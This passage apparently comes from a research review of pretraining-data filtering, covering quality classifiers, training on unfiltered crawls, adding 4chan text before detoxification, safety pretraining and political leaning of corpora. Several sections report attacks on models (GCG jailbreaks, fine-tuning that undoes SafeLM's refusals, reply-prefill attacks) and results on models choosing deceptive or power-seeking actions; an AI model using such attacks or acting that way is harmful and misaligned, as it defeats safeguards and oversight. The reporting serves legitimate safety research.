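Filters also select among pages of the same kind. Soldaini and colleagues tested C4's rule about closing punctuation, applied to paragraphs, and found that it alone gave better results than Gopher's full set of rules or C4's. Combining it with Gopher's rules worked best. The punctuation rule marked 22.7% of the text for removal, compared with 15.2% for Gopher's rules. FineWeb's developers rejected the punctuation rule because it removed too much text. Both teams may have been right for their own purposes,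 since a rule can improve the text on average and still remove more than a developer can spare. On a forum, much of the removed text would come from people who don't bother with full stops.

Wettig and colleagues also trained models on the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers scored highest, using the same amount of text each time. The table includes their format mixture for comparison. Lower numbers are better in the last row.

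| Test | No selection | Format mixture | FineWeb-Edu's classifier | DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.3 | 31.7 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 62.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 34.0 | 35.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 60.9 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Social IQa | 49.9 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 51.6 | 53.4 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
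| Perplexity on unselected web text | 12.1 | 12.5 | 14.7 | 14.0 |

DCLM's classifier raised the average by 3.5 points, the largest gain from any single method in the table. Nearly half of its total gain came from the two sets of school science questions. Wettig and colleagues left out a tenth test, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its results seemed unreliable. On BoolQ, the model trained on DCLM's selection scored 9.4 points below the model trained on unselected text, so including the test would have reduced DCLM's average gain to about 2.2 points.

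Scores on Social IQa roughly rise with the share of discussion in the training data. DCLM's classifier, which increases that share, led to the highest score, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the format mixture, which reduce it, led to the lowest. This is only weak evidence that forum conversations teach a model something about people, because the differences are small, each method also changed many other things, and the discussion model in the register study did not stand out on this test.

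Perplexity (last row) was higher for both classifiers than for random selection. The models trained on text the classifiers selected were better at answering exam questions but worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

Adding the topic and format mixture to DCLM's classifier raised its average score from 55.1 to 56.1, although the mixture includes about half as much discussion as the classifier would select alone. The mixture also includes far more tutorials and academic writing, which may explain the gain.

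### Finding good text or removing bad text

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether quality classifiers work by finding text that resembles their good examples. If so, training a language model on the good examples themselves should work even better, given enough of them. They first trained a classifier using OpenOrca, a collection of questions and model-written answers, and used the top-scoring 20% of a huge web corpus as a new, practically unlimited set of good examples. Then they trained a second classifier to recognise that set and kept the top 1% of what it scored.

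A model trained directly on the new good examples answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, while one trained on the second classifier's selection answered 53.8%, so the filtered text was better training material than the examples it was meant to resemble.

To explain this, the researchers sorted KnowledgePile, a set of good examples, by classifier score and divided it into tenths. As they made the filter stricter, models became better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. Because the scores penalise text that is common on the web, the classifier in effect filters the good examples too, favouring those that least resemble ordinary web pages.

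The difference also appeared with another method, which samples web pages to match the good examples as a whole. When OpenOrca was the target, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on test questions.

These results only partly support the researchers' view that filters help mainly by removing bad text. Keeping only 1% of a corpus discards far more than junk, yet test scores usually kept improving as the filter became stricter. The researchers also conclude that these classifiers bring the training text closer to the tests, which seems better supported. Most of their experiments used ARC-Easy, and the best results came from using ARC-Easy's own questions as the classifier's examples of good text.

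This matters for forums because a filter can raise a model's exam scores by removing text whose only fault is that it doesn't resemble an exam. A thread in which eight people argue about rents isn't junk, but it has little in common with a school science question.

### Training on unfiltered web text

In the experiments described so far, every model had as much text as it could use in the time available. Mohri and colleagues studied training when computing is plentiful and text is scarce. They took random samples of Common Crawl, which they call pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the text as often as was useful, and compared the best results from each version of the text.

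Their five filters ranged from single rules, such as the English check, to the full set of RefinedWeb-style rules and the complete DCLM-Baseline process. On the smallest pool, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached lower loss when trained on unfiltered text than on text from any of the five filters. This happened even though the researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbook-style writing, all much cleaner than the raw crawl. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

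Filtering was at a disadvantage here because DCLM-Baseline keeps only 2.1% of the tokens, about 14 million out of 670 million, and a large model soon runs through so little text. The researchers therefore also trained on 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The unfiltered pool and the looser filters still did better with enough training.

The larger the pool, the more training a model needed before unfiltered text gave better results than the RefinedWeb version. For a model of 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion, so the training required grew about 150-fold while the pool grew 15-fold. Larger models needed fewer passes. A model of 80 million parameters did better with unfiltered text on the smallest pool but apparently never would on the largest.

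Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much training computation it would take for unfiltered text to beat text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. They assumed a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which is nearly all of Common Crawl up to 2023. Two methods of extrapolation both gave about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest training runs they cite, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

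Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, using 10³⁰ operations for four passes over 240 trillion tokens would mean a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested. It covers only the RefinedWeb rules, so it doesn't predict when unfiltered text would beat text selected by a quality classifier.

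### Shuffled words and random strings

To find out how much junk a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added text that was much worse than forum spam. One kind was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters. The other was web pages from outside the pool, with each page's words shuffled. Some runs included up to eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

Shuffled pages and random strings both harmed the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, most of the models trained with shuffled pages beat the one trained on the original pool after about 11 billion tokens. The exception, which had eight times as much shuffled text, was still improving. Random strings generally didn't help, but they did less harm to larger models.

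Shuffled pages still contain information about which words go together, such as "Paris" and "France". Since 11 billion tokens amounts to about 16 passes over the original pool, even scrambled new pages could be more useful than another pass over the same text. The experiment is good evidence that large models can learn from messy text, but it does not show that the messiness itself is useful.

The one clear exception was the first token of a document, where training on shuffled pages gave no advantage in prediction. At that point, a model has no earlier words that indicate whether the page is in order. Further into the page, it can detect disorder and adjust its predictions.

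We can learn little about repeated spam from these experiments. A pool of 670 million tokens is such a small part of 240 trillion that an advertisement on 60,000 pages would have only about a one-in-six chance of appearing in it. The researchers acknowledge that duplicates probably have little effect on their results. Training on a full crawl would repeat that advertisement thousands of times, and Hernandez and colleagues found that this kind of repetition can be very damaging.

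### Why capacity matters

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why large models tolerate bad text. Suppose the training data contains n separate patterns, such as the typical wording of news, forum threads and spam. A model of rank r has room for r of them. If the model can always tell which kind of text it is reading, its lowest possible error is

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₙ + noise,

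where the σ² values measure how much each pattern matters to the total error, from largest to smallest. The model learns the r most important patterns and misses the rest. Once r reaches n, only the unavoidable noise remains.

Suppose a crawl is 50% spam, 30% articles and 20% forum threads, each kind of text is one pattern, and failing to learn a pattern adds an error equal to its share of the crawl. A model with room for one pattern learns the spam, because that reduces its total error most. If a developer deletes the spam, the same model learns the articles instead. A model with room for all three learns the articles and threads equally well with or without the spam.

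This is an explanation after the fact, based on a linear model far simpler than a language model. It also shows only why bad text need not do harm. Any benefit must come from useful information in the pages a filter would have deleted.

The assumption that a model can tell the kinds apart is important for forums. Spam usually looks like spam, but a confident mistake in a helpful tone looks just like a correct answer. Mohri and colleagues expect such text to do real damage, since a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen may learn exactly that. In a second simple model, they show that filtering improves answers only if it removes wrong statements at a higher rate than right ones. If a share p of the relevant statements are right, and the filter keeps a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, the share that are right afterwards is

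pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A language model checked pages from Common Crawl against exam questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, so about 94% of the pages that did either were right. A filter that kept 10% of the right pages and 5% of the wrong ones would raise this share to 97%, but it would discard 90% of the right pages. The check covered only a few subjects with settled answers, while forum arguments often concern questions without one, such as whether a city should cap rents.

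Mohri and colleagues did not measure whether their models wrote abusive text or had unpleasant traits, and they did no post-training. They found that unfiltered text can improve prediction, but a model with enough capacity can learn to predict both encyclopedias and abuse. Their finding is not a reason to think that unfiltered text produces a better-behaved assistant.

### Why the best filter changes with the model and the test

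The case for strict filtering is strongest when a developer has far more text than the model can use. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. One source, a version of FineWeb, had 4.13 trillion tokens, so they could discard 96% of it without repeating any text in training. Their method groups similar pages and has a language model rate a sample from each group. If the ratings mostly agree, it keeps or rejects the whole group; otherwise, it splits the group into smaller ones. Models trained on the selected pages did significantly better on eight standard tests than models trained on random pages.

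That advantage shrinks as training gets longer. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer can train on 1 trillion tokens without repeating a page but would have to go through the dataset about eight times to train on 30 trillion. If the RefinedWeb rules keep 13% of a 240-trillion-token crawl, the same share they kept of Mohri and colleagues' sample, they would leave about 31 trillion tokens, enough for the longer run in a single pass. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, so the looser filter becomes more attractive for the longer run.

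This also helps explain why a mild quality filter worked best in Longpre and colleagues' experiments on C4, where stricter filters forced more repetition.

For Mohri and colleagues' smallest model, most of the filters still gave better results than unfiltered text even after about 150 passes over the data. The capacity argument suggests why, since a small model that uses its limited capacity on menus and spam has less left for anything else. Ablations on small models may therefore lead developers to choose filters that are too strict for the large models they eventually build.

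The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of two filters. FineWeb-Edu's classifier beat DCLM's on MMLU but fell below random selection on HellaSwag. Both classifiers raised average test scores but made models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Developers will tend to favour educational pages if they judge filters by science exams, and looser filters if they judge them by how well the model predicts varied writing.

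These differences affect a lot of forum text because both classifiers delete most discussion pages. Deleting those pages probably does little harm to the standard test scores of a small model trained briefly. Developers have a better reason to keep them if they would otherwise repeat the same clean pages many times, though none of these studies compared an extra pass over clean text with a first pass over forum threads.

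## Training runs that add hostile forum text and then detoxify the model

Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's training data partly because it expected later safety training to work better on a model that had seen some. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding hostile forum text to training data. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on C4 and posts from 4chan's politics board, then tried several ways of making them less toxic. The models trained with 4chan text were more toxic at first, but after most of these treatments they were less toxic than a model trained on C4 alone.

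All the models used the open OLMo-1B design and the same amount of C4 text. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which raised the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained each mixture twice, from different random starting points. They got their best results at 10%, about 2 billion tokens of 4chan. They do not recommend using 25%, and included it only to make sure the range they tested covered the best amount.

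### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations lie further along that direction when the text involves the concept. A model learns more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

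Li and colleagues suggest that concepts rare in the training text get directions that overlap heavily with those of more common concepts. If a corpus contains little abuse, the direction for toxicity might lie close to the one for medicine. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then disturb what it writes about medicine. Training on more toxic text should give toxicity a more separate direction, which a developer could suppress with less damage.

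They measure this overlap as entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with a length of 1, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j.

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions also count as fully entangled. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have a product of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the medicine direction, compared with 2 units if the product is 0.2.

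They first tested the idea on a tiny model whose activations had only four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources, each producing four different sequences of symbols, so it had 12 features to represent. In general, if N features share M dimensions, the highest entanglement among them is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)),

which is 0.43 for 12 features in four dimensions. The researchers made one source rarer than the other two and trained the model ten times for each amount of data. The rare source's features were more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

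This supports the claim that scarcity increases overlap. But the model had only four dimensions, far fewer than a language model has, and the experiment did not test whether lower entanglement makes a feature easier to suppress.

### Detecting toxicity inside the models

In the language models, Li and colleagues measured how easily toxicity could be detected, rather than how entangled it was. They trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They tested the probes on 8,960 ToxiGen statements about minorities, which people had rated for toxicity.

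On held-out statements, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the C4 model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads where probes were unusually accurate, and the researchers' main detoxification method relies on the heads with the most accurate probes.

A more accurate probe does not prove that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts, so the overlap explanation is plausible but untested in the relevant models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support for the role of frequency. It found that three language models were more likely to represent a kind of fact in a simple linear form when the two parts of such facts appeared together more often in pretraining. That finding may not apply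 to hostility, which is a manner of writing rather than a fact.

The 4chan text had little effect on general knowledge. Among models compared after equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These scores are not far above guessing, so tests of models this weak could miss a larger effect. The average score on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%.

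### Steering and preference training

The main detoxification method was steering, which shifts a model's activations while it writes and leaves its parameters unchanged. The researchers chose the 30 attention heads that best detected toxicity and moved their activations away from the toxic direction. In simplified form,

new activation = old activation − s × v,

where v is the toxic direction and s is the strength of the push. They tried weak, medium and strong settings.

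They also tried three better-known methods. The first was a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text. The second was ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded each model's loss on ordinary web text to measure damage to its general ability. Lower numbers are better in the table, and "4chan" means the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

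| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 4chan | RealToxicity: C4 only | RealToxicity: 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
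| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The DPO result is the strongest evidence for adding 4chan text. The 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the C4 model's, at almost the same loss. DPO is also a form of preference training, which developers commonly use on real assistants. A 5% share of 4chan text gave much of the benefit, with scores of 33.9 and 19.9 after DPO. At 20%, the scores were 29.3 and 16.0, higher than at 10% but still well below the C4 model's.

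Ordinary fine-tuning removed the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had caused, but left the 4chan model only about two points better than the C4 model on each test. With two training runs per mixture, a gap that small could be due to chance.

### Comparing steered models at equal cost

Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores in the table, but it also made the models much worse at predicting text. It raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which means the model gave the correct next token about 46% less probability. The C4 model's loss rose by 0.28, which corresponds to about 24% less probability.

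At the medium and strong settings, steering damaged the 4chan model more than the C4 model. The simplest reading of the overlap hypothesis predicts the opposite. However, the same setting may shift the two models' activations by different amounts, so comparing them at similar loss is fairer.

Medium steering gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these similar losses, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8). The two were roughly tied on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 for the 4chan model against 13.3), especially given the C4 model's slightly higher loss.

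The 4chan model did better than the C4 model under weak steering. It scored 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model needed medium steering to reach 20.4, at a loss of 2.72. The 4chan model's advantage on this test disappeared as the steering became stronger.

The large advantage on ToxiGen may be partly due to the choice of test. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. If they took the steering directions from the same probes, the method would be better suited to ToxiGen than to sentences from elsewhere.

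The researchers also tested the models against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the C4 model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. A gap of 7.5 points on 200 requests could easily be due to chance, and the 4chan model also lost more of its general ability under strong steering.

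### Other explanations for the 4chan result

The 4chan models were trained on more text than the C4 model, about 11% more at the 4chan share that worked best. The researchers kept the amount of C4 fixed so that a loss of clean text could not affect the results, but the total therefore varied. An 11% increase is unlikely to explain why DPO worked so much better. The larger problem is that the researchers did not train a model with the same amount of some other new text, such as posts from a civil forum.

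Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the hostility itself helped. Because of C4's word list, the C4 model's training data contained little of the vocabulary that toxic writing uses. The 4chan posts added it, but medical pages, novels and arguments about discrimination might have added some of it too. A developer who stopped using the word list might get part of the same benefit.

Li and colleagues overstate the contrast when they describe C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. The audits found some hateful pages in C4, and only a third of the posts on the 4chan board had high profanity scores. The other posts include a lot of ordinary discussion, which could have affected the model.

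The study measured toxicity only with Perspective, which can wrongly flag text that mentions minorities. ToxiGen is about minorities, so a model could lower its toxicity score by avoiding the subject. Human raters could have checked for this. The study also measured loss only on general web text, so it does not show whether detoxification made the models worse at African American English, as it did in earlier experiments.

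Model size is the hardest limitation to judge. A larger model has more dimensions, so a rare concept may not need to share its direction as much. Larger models also train on far more text. If only 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were hateful, it would contain 30 billion tokens of hate, over ten times the amount of 4chan text used to train the best model in this experiment. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* found that a kind of fact was likely to have a good linear representation once its parts had appeared together often enough, even early in training. If toxicity works the same way, commercial training data may already include enough toxic text, and adding more would only make the base model worse.

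### Pretraining only on safe text

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model. The closest evidence comes from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried to make pretraining text safer and found that deleting harmful text did not work on its own. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text. They then trained each model to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on school maths problems, which can weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are harmless.

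The model pretrained on the original text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for a model pretrained only on pages that scored 0. Maini and colleagues think the second model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. It may also have complied more often because it trained on a narrower range of text.

Rewriting harmful pages worked better than deleting them. A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the context and the danger. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding these rewritten pages to the safe ones lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding invented conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Labeling the remaining harmful text and using those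 labels when generating text lowered it to about 8%.

The full set of changes also improved the base model, which completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for the ordinary base model. Adding 4chan text made base models worse. The difference matters to anyone who plans to release a base model or let others fine-tune it.

The results of *Safety Pretraining* therefore match the 4chan study's finding that the cleanest text does not produce the safest model, but they do not support adding raw abuse. The original text in its comparison was mostly educational web pages, which contain few hostile threads. Its main test also measured whether a model would help with things like hacking or fraud, which a model can do without using hostile language.

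Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, continued this work with 600 billion tokens per model. They began with safe text and introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that received the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more clearly when the additions began earlier, much as they did in the 4chan models. The team overlaps with the one behind *Safety Pretraining*, so this is not an independent replication. The runs also added harmful material only in rewritten or labelled form.

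Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found limits to these methods in *Beyond Safe Data*, where they attacked SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. SafeLM refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but complied with more than 75% after fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers. Safer pretraining may protect a model from accidental damage but not from someone trying to undo its training.

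*Beyond Safe Data* also describes an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. Small models trained on text about this world were allowed to learn that a drug causes heart failure, but were not supposed to name a drug when someone asked how to cause it. After all such answers were deleted from pretraining, a model still gave them in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the start of its reply. Rewriting the answers as warnings instead led to a higher rate, 43.0%. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect made nearly all the attacks fail, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

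Rewriting did worse than deletion here, whereas in *Safety Pretraining* it did better. A model still learns the dangerous fact from a warning that names the drug, so the results from the artificial world apply more to filtering dangerous knowledge than to filtering insults.

### Tests on other kinds of unwanted text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in models with 6.9 billion parameters, though the unwanted text was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Each model chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. When about 1% of the pretraining text consisted of invented documents about badly behaved AI, the base model chose the bad action 51% of the time, up from 45% without them. After fine-tuning and DPO, however, it chose the bad action less often than the model trained without those documents. Tice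 and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here too.

Other results in the same study support using cleaner text. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the base model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on those added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Some ways of adding the bad documents also left a model worse after post-training, so the reversal does not always occur.

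In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made the kind of comparison that the 4chan study lacks. They trained six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on another 500 million tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy. One copy received safety text, which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. The others received web pages, mathematics and other material. All six then had the same fine-tuning, followed by DPO with UltraFeedback, the preference dataset that Li and colleagues also used.

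The copies behaved almost identically after fine-tuning. DPO then lowered the rate at which they refused harmful requests, by 24.0 percentage points for the copy given safety text and 32.2 for the copy given ordinary web text. The other copies gained little or no protection from this drop, so extra training alone cannot explain the difference. This supports the general claim that pretraining text can change how a model responds to later training.

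The benefit depended on the safety text coming last, and it nearly vanished when the added text was tiny compared with all the earlier training. The unsafe drafts also came with criticism, which 4chan posts do not. Context also helped in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which fine-tuned a model on toxic ChangeMyView replies. When the training prompts asked for a mean reply, harassment scores were usually lower than with a comparison method.

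The table puts the main results together. The measures differ from study to study, but lower is always better.

| Study | Change to the pretraining text | What the figures measure | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10% 4chan text added | ToxiGen score of the base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 10% 4chan text added | ToxiGen score after DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
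| Maini and colleagues | Only the safest pages kept | Compliance with harmful requests after maths training | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Maini and colleagues | Safe pages plus rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | Compliance with harmful requests after maths training | 38.8% | 20.0% |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about badly behaved AI added | Bad choices by the base model | 45% | 51% |
| Tice and colleagues | Most discussion of AI removed | Bad choices by the base model | 45% | 31% |
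| Tice and colleagues | Documents about well-behaved AI added | Bad choices after post-training, with a prompt | 34% | 9% |
| Lu and colleagues | Safety text added last | Refusals lost during DPO, in percentage points | 32.2 | 24.0 |

A model can sometimes learn to refuse unwanted content without having seen it in training. Rathi and Radford trained models with medical text removed, then taught them to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with individual medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

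Rathi and Radford explain why hostility may be different. A model trained without medical text can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but insults often use ordinary words that the model has seen many times in harmless sentences. To recognise "Reading comprehension is your friend" as an insult, it must have learned how people use such remarks in an argument.

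## Effects on political leaning and character

A low toxicity score means only that a model rarely produces text most readers would find rude. Its output may still favour one political side, express distrust of users or recommend revenge in polite language. Researchers have mostly studied such traits through continued training of a finished model on one kind of text. A few have instead changed a small share of a full corpus, which is closer to what a developer does when filtering forums.

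### How researchers measure leaning and character

Questionnaires take the least work of the methods for measuring political leaning. In the political compass test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements. Their answers are converted into two scores from −10 to 10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (liberal to conservative).

In other tests, the model reads about a situation and chooses an action. In one question from TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about personality, a user wants to destroy someone's business as payback. Two of the four replies, hacking the business and spreading rumours about it, count towards a psychopathy score, so a model that answered at random would score 50%. Researchers can also let a model write freely and have people or another model rate the text, which takes more work but is closer to ordinary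 use.

Questionnaires are weak evidence about how a model will behave. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave substantively different answers to the political compass test when they did not have to pick one of its options. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the statements, with the way the prompt forced a choice, and when they could answer at length. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing earlier work in which models leaned in the same direction on several instruments, but it treats its own results only as evidence about fixed-choice answers.

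Models are also poor at describing themselves. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether 25 models' agreement with statements about their traits matched their choices in scenarios based on the same statements. The models that reported a trait most strongly often did not show it most strongly in the scenarios.

The questionnaires may be partly to blame. Most such studies use the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits, which *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out has limited power to predict behaviour. Trait categories designed for people may also fit language models badly. To rule that out, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire about traits derived from the behaviour of language models. The researchers compared the answers with 2,500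 samples of the models' writing, rated by 151 people and three judge models. Self-reports matched behaviour only for verbosity. The paper also warns that judge models can agree with each other and still differ from human raters.

A model's answers on a questionnaire can differ greatly from its behavior. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a model on documents that described AI users as exploitative. The model then reported unusually low trust in other people on a questionnaire, but in a game with strangers it handed over more money than the original model did.

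### Training on partisan Reddit and news text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether forum text can change a model's politics. They built six corpora of similar size from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist text on Reddit and news sites. The centrist Reddit text came from sections that were not about politics. They then continued training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus and gave the resulting models the political compass test.

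RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers had it complete the sentence "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and the researchers used a separate classifier to determine whether the response agreed.

The models generally moved left when trained on left-leaning text and right when trained on right-leaning text. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and training on more partisan text for longer did not push RoBERTa to the extremes of the scale.

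Training on Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. News changed the economic score more, by an average of 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. The Reddit average for social views is hard to reconcile with the six-point shift, which alone would bring the average over three corpora to 2.0. Perhaps shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

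Feng and colleagues used a classifier to remove potentially hateful posts from their text before training. A toxicity filter can therefore leave a corpus's political leaning largely intact, because people can argue for either side politely.

The researchers also trained the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples each time. Overall accuracy on the main dataset hardly differed, ranging from 88.3% to 88.8%. The differences were larger when they scored each target group separately:

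| Target of the hate speech | Left Reddit | Right Reddit | Left news | Right news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Women | 87.4 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The first claim fits the table well, but the second is less certain because the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text was the worst of the four at detecting hate against men.

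These differences are small, but they could matter for toxicity filters. A filter based on a model with a political leaning may miss more hate against some groups than others, and the filtered corpus would then have the same imbalance.

### Political content of open corpora

Experiments with continued training show that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but developers do not usually end training with only one side's posts. To find out what real training data contains, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 are the corpora for the main and final stages of pretraining the open model OLMo 3.

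| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, though most documents were neutral. The true imbalance may be larger, because the two models detected 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a set of news articles labelled by people. Leaving out Reddit does not remove the imbalance, since RefinedWeb excludes all Reddit pages and still leans further left than Dolma 3.

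Ceron and colleagues then compared the views in the data with the views of models trained on it, using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. To avoid the weaknesses of a single questionnaire, they gave each model 72 versions of every statement and collected 30 answers to each version. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the correlation between a dataset's position and the position of the model trained on it averaged 0.88.

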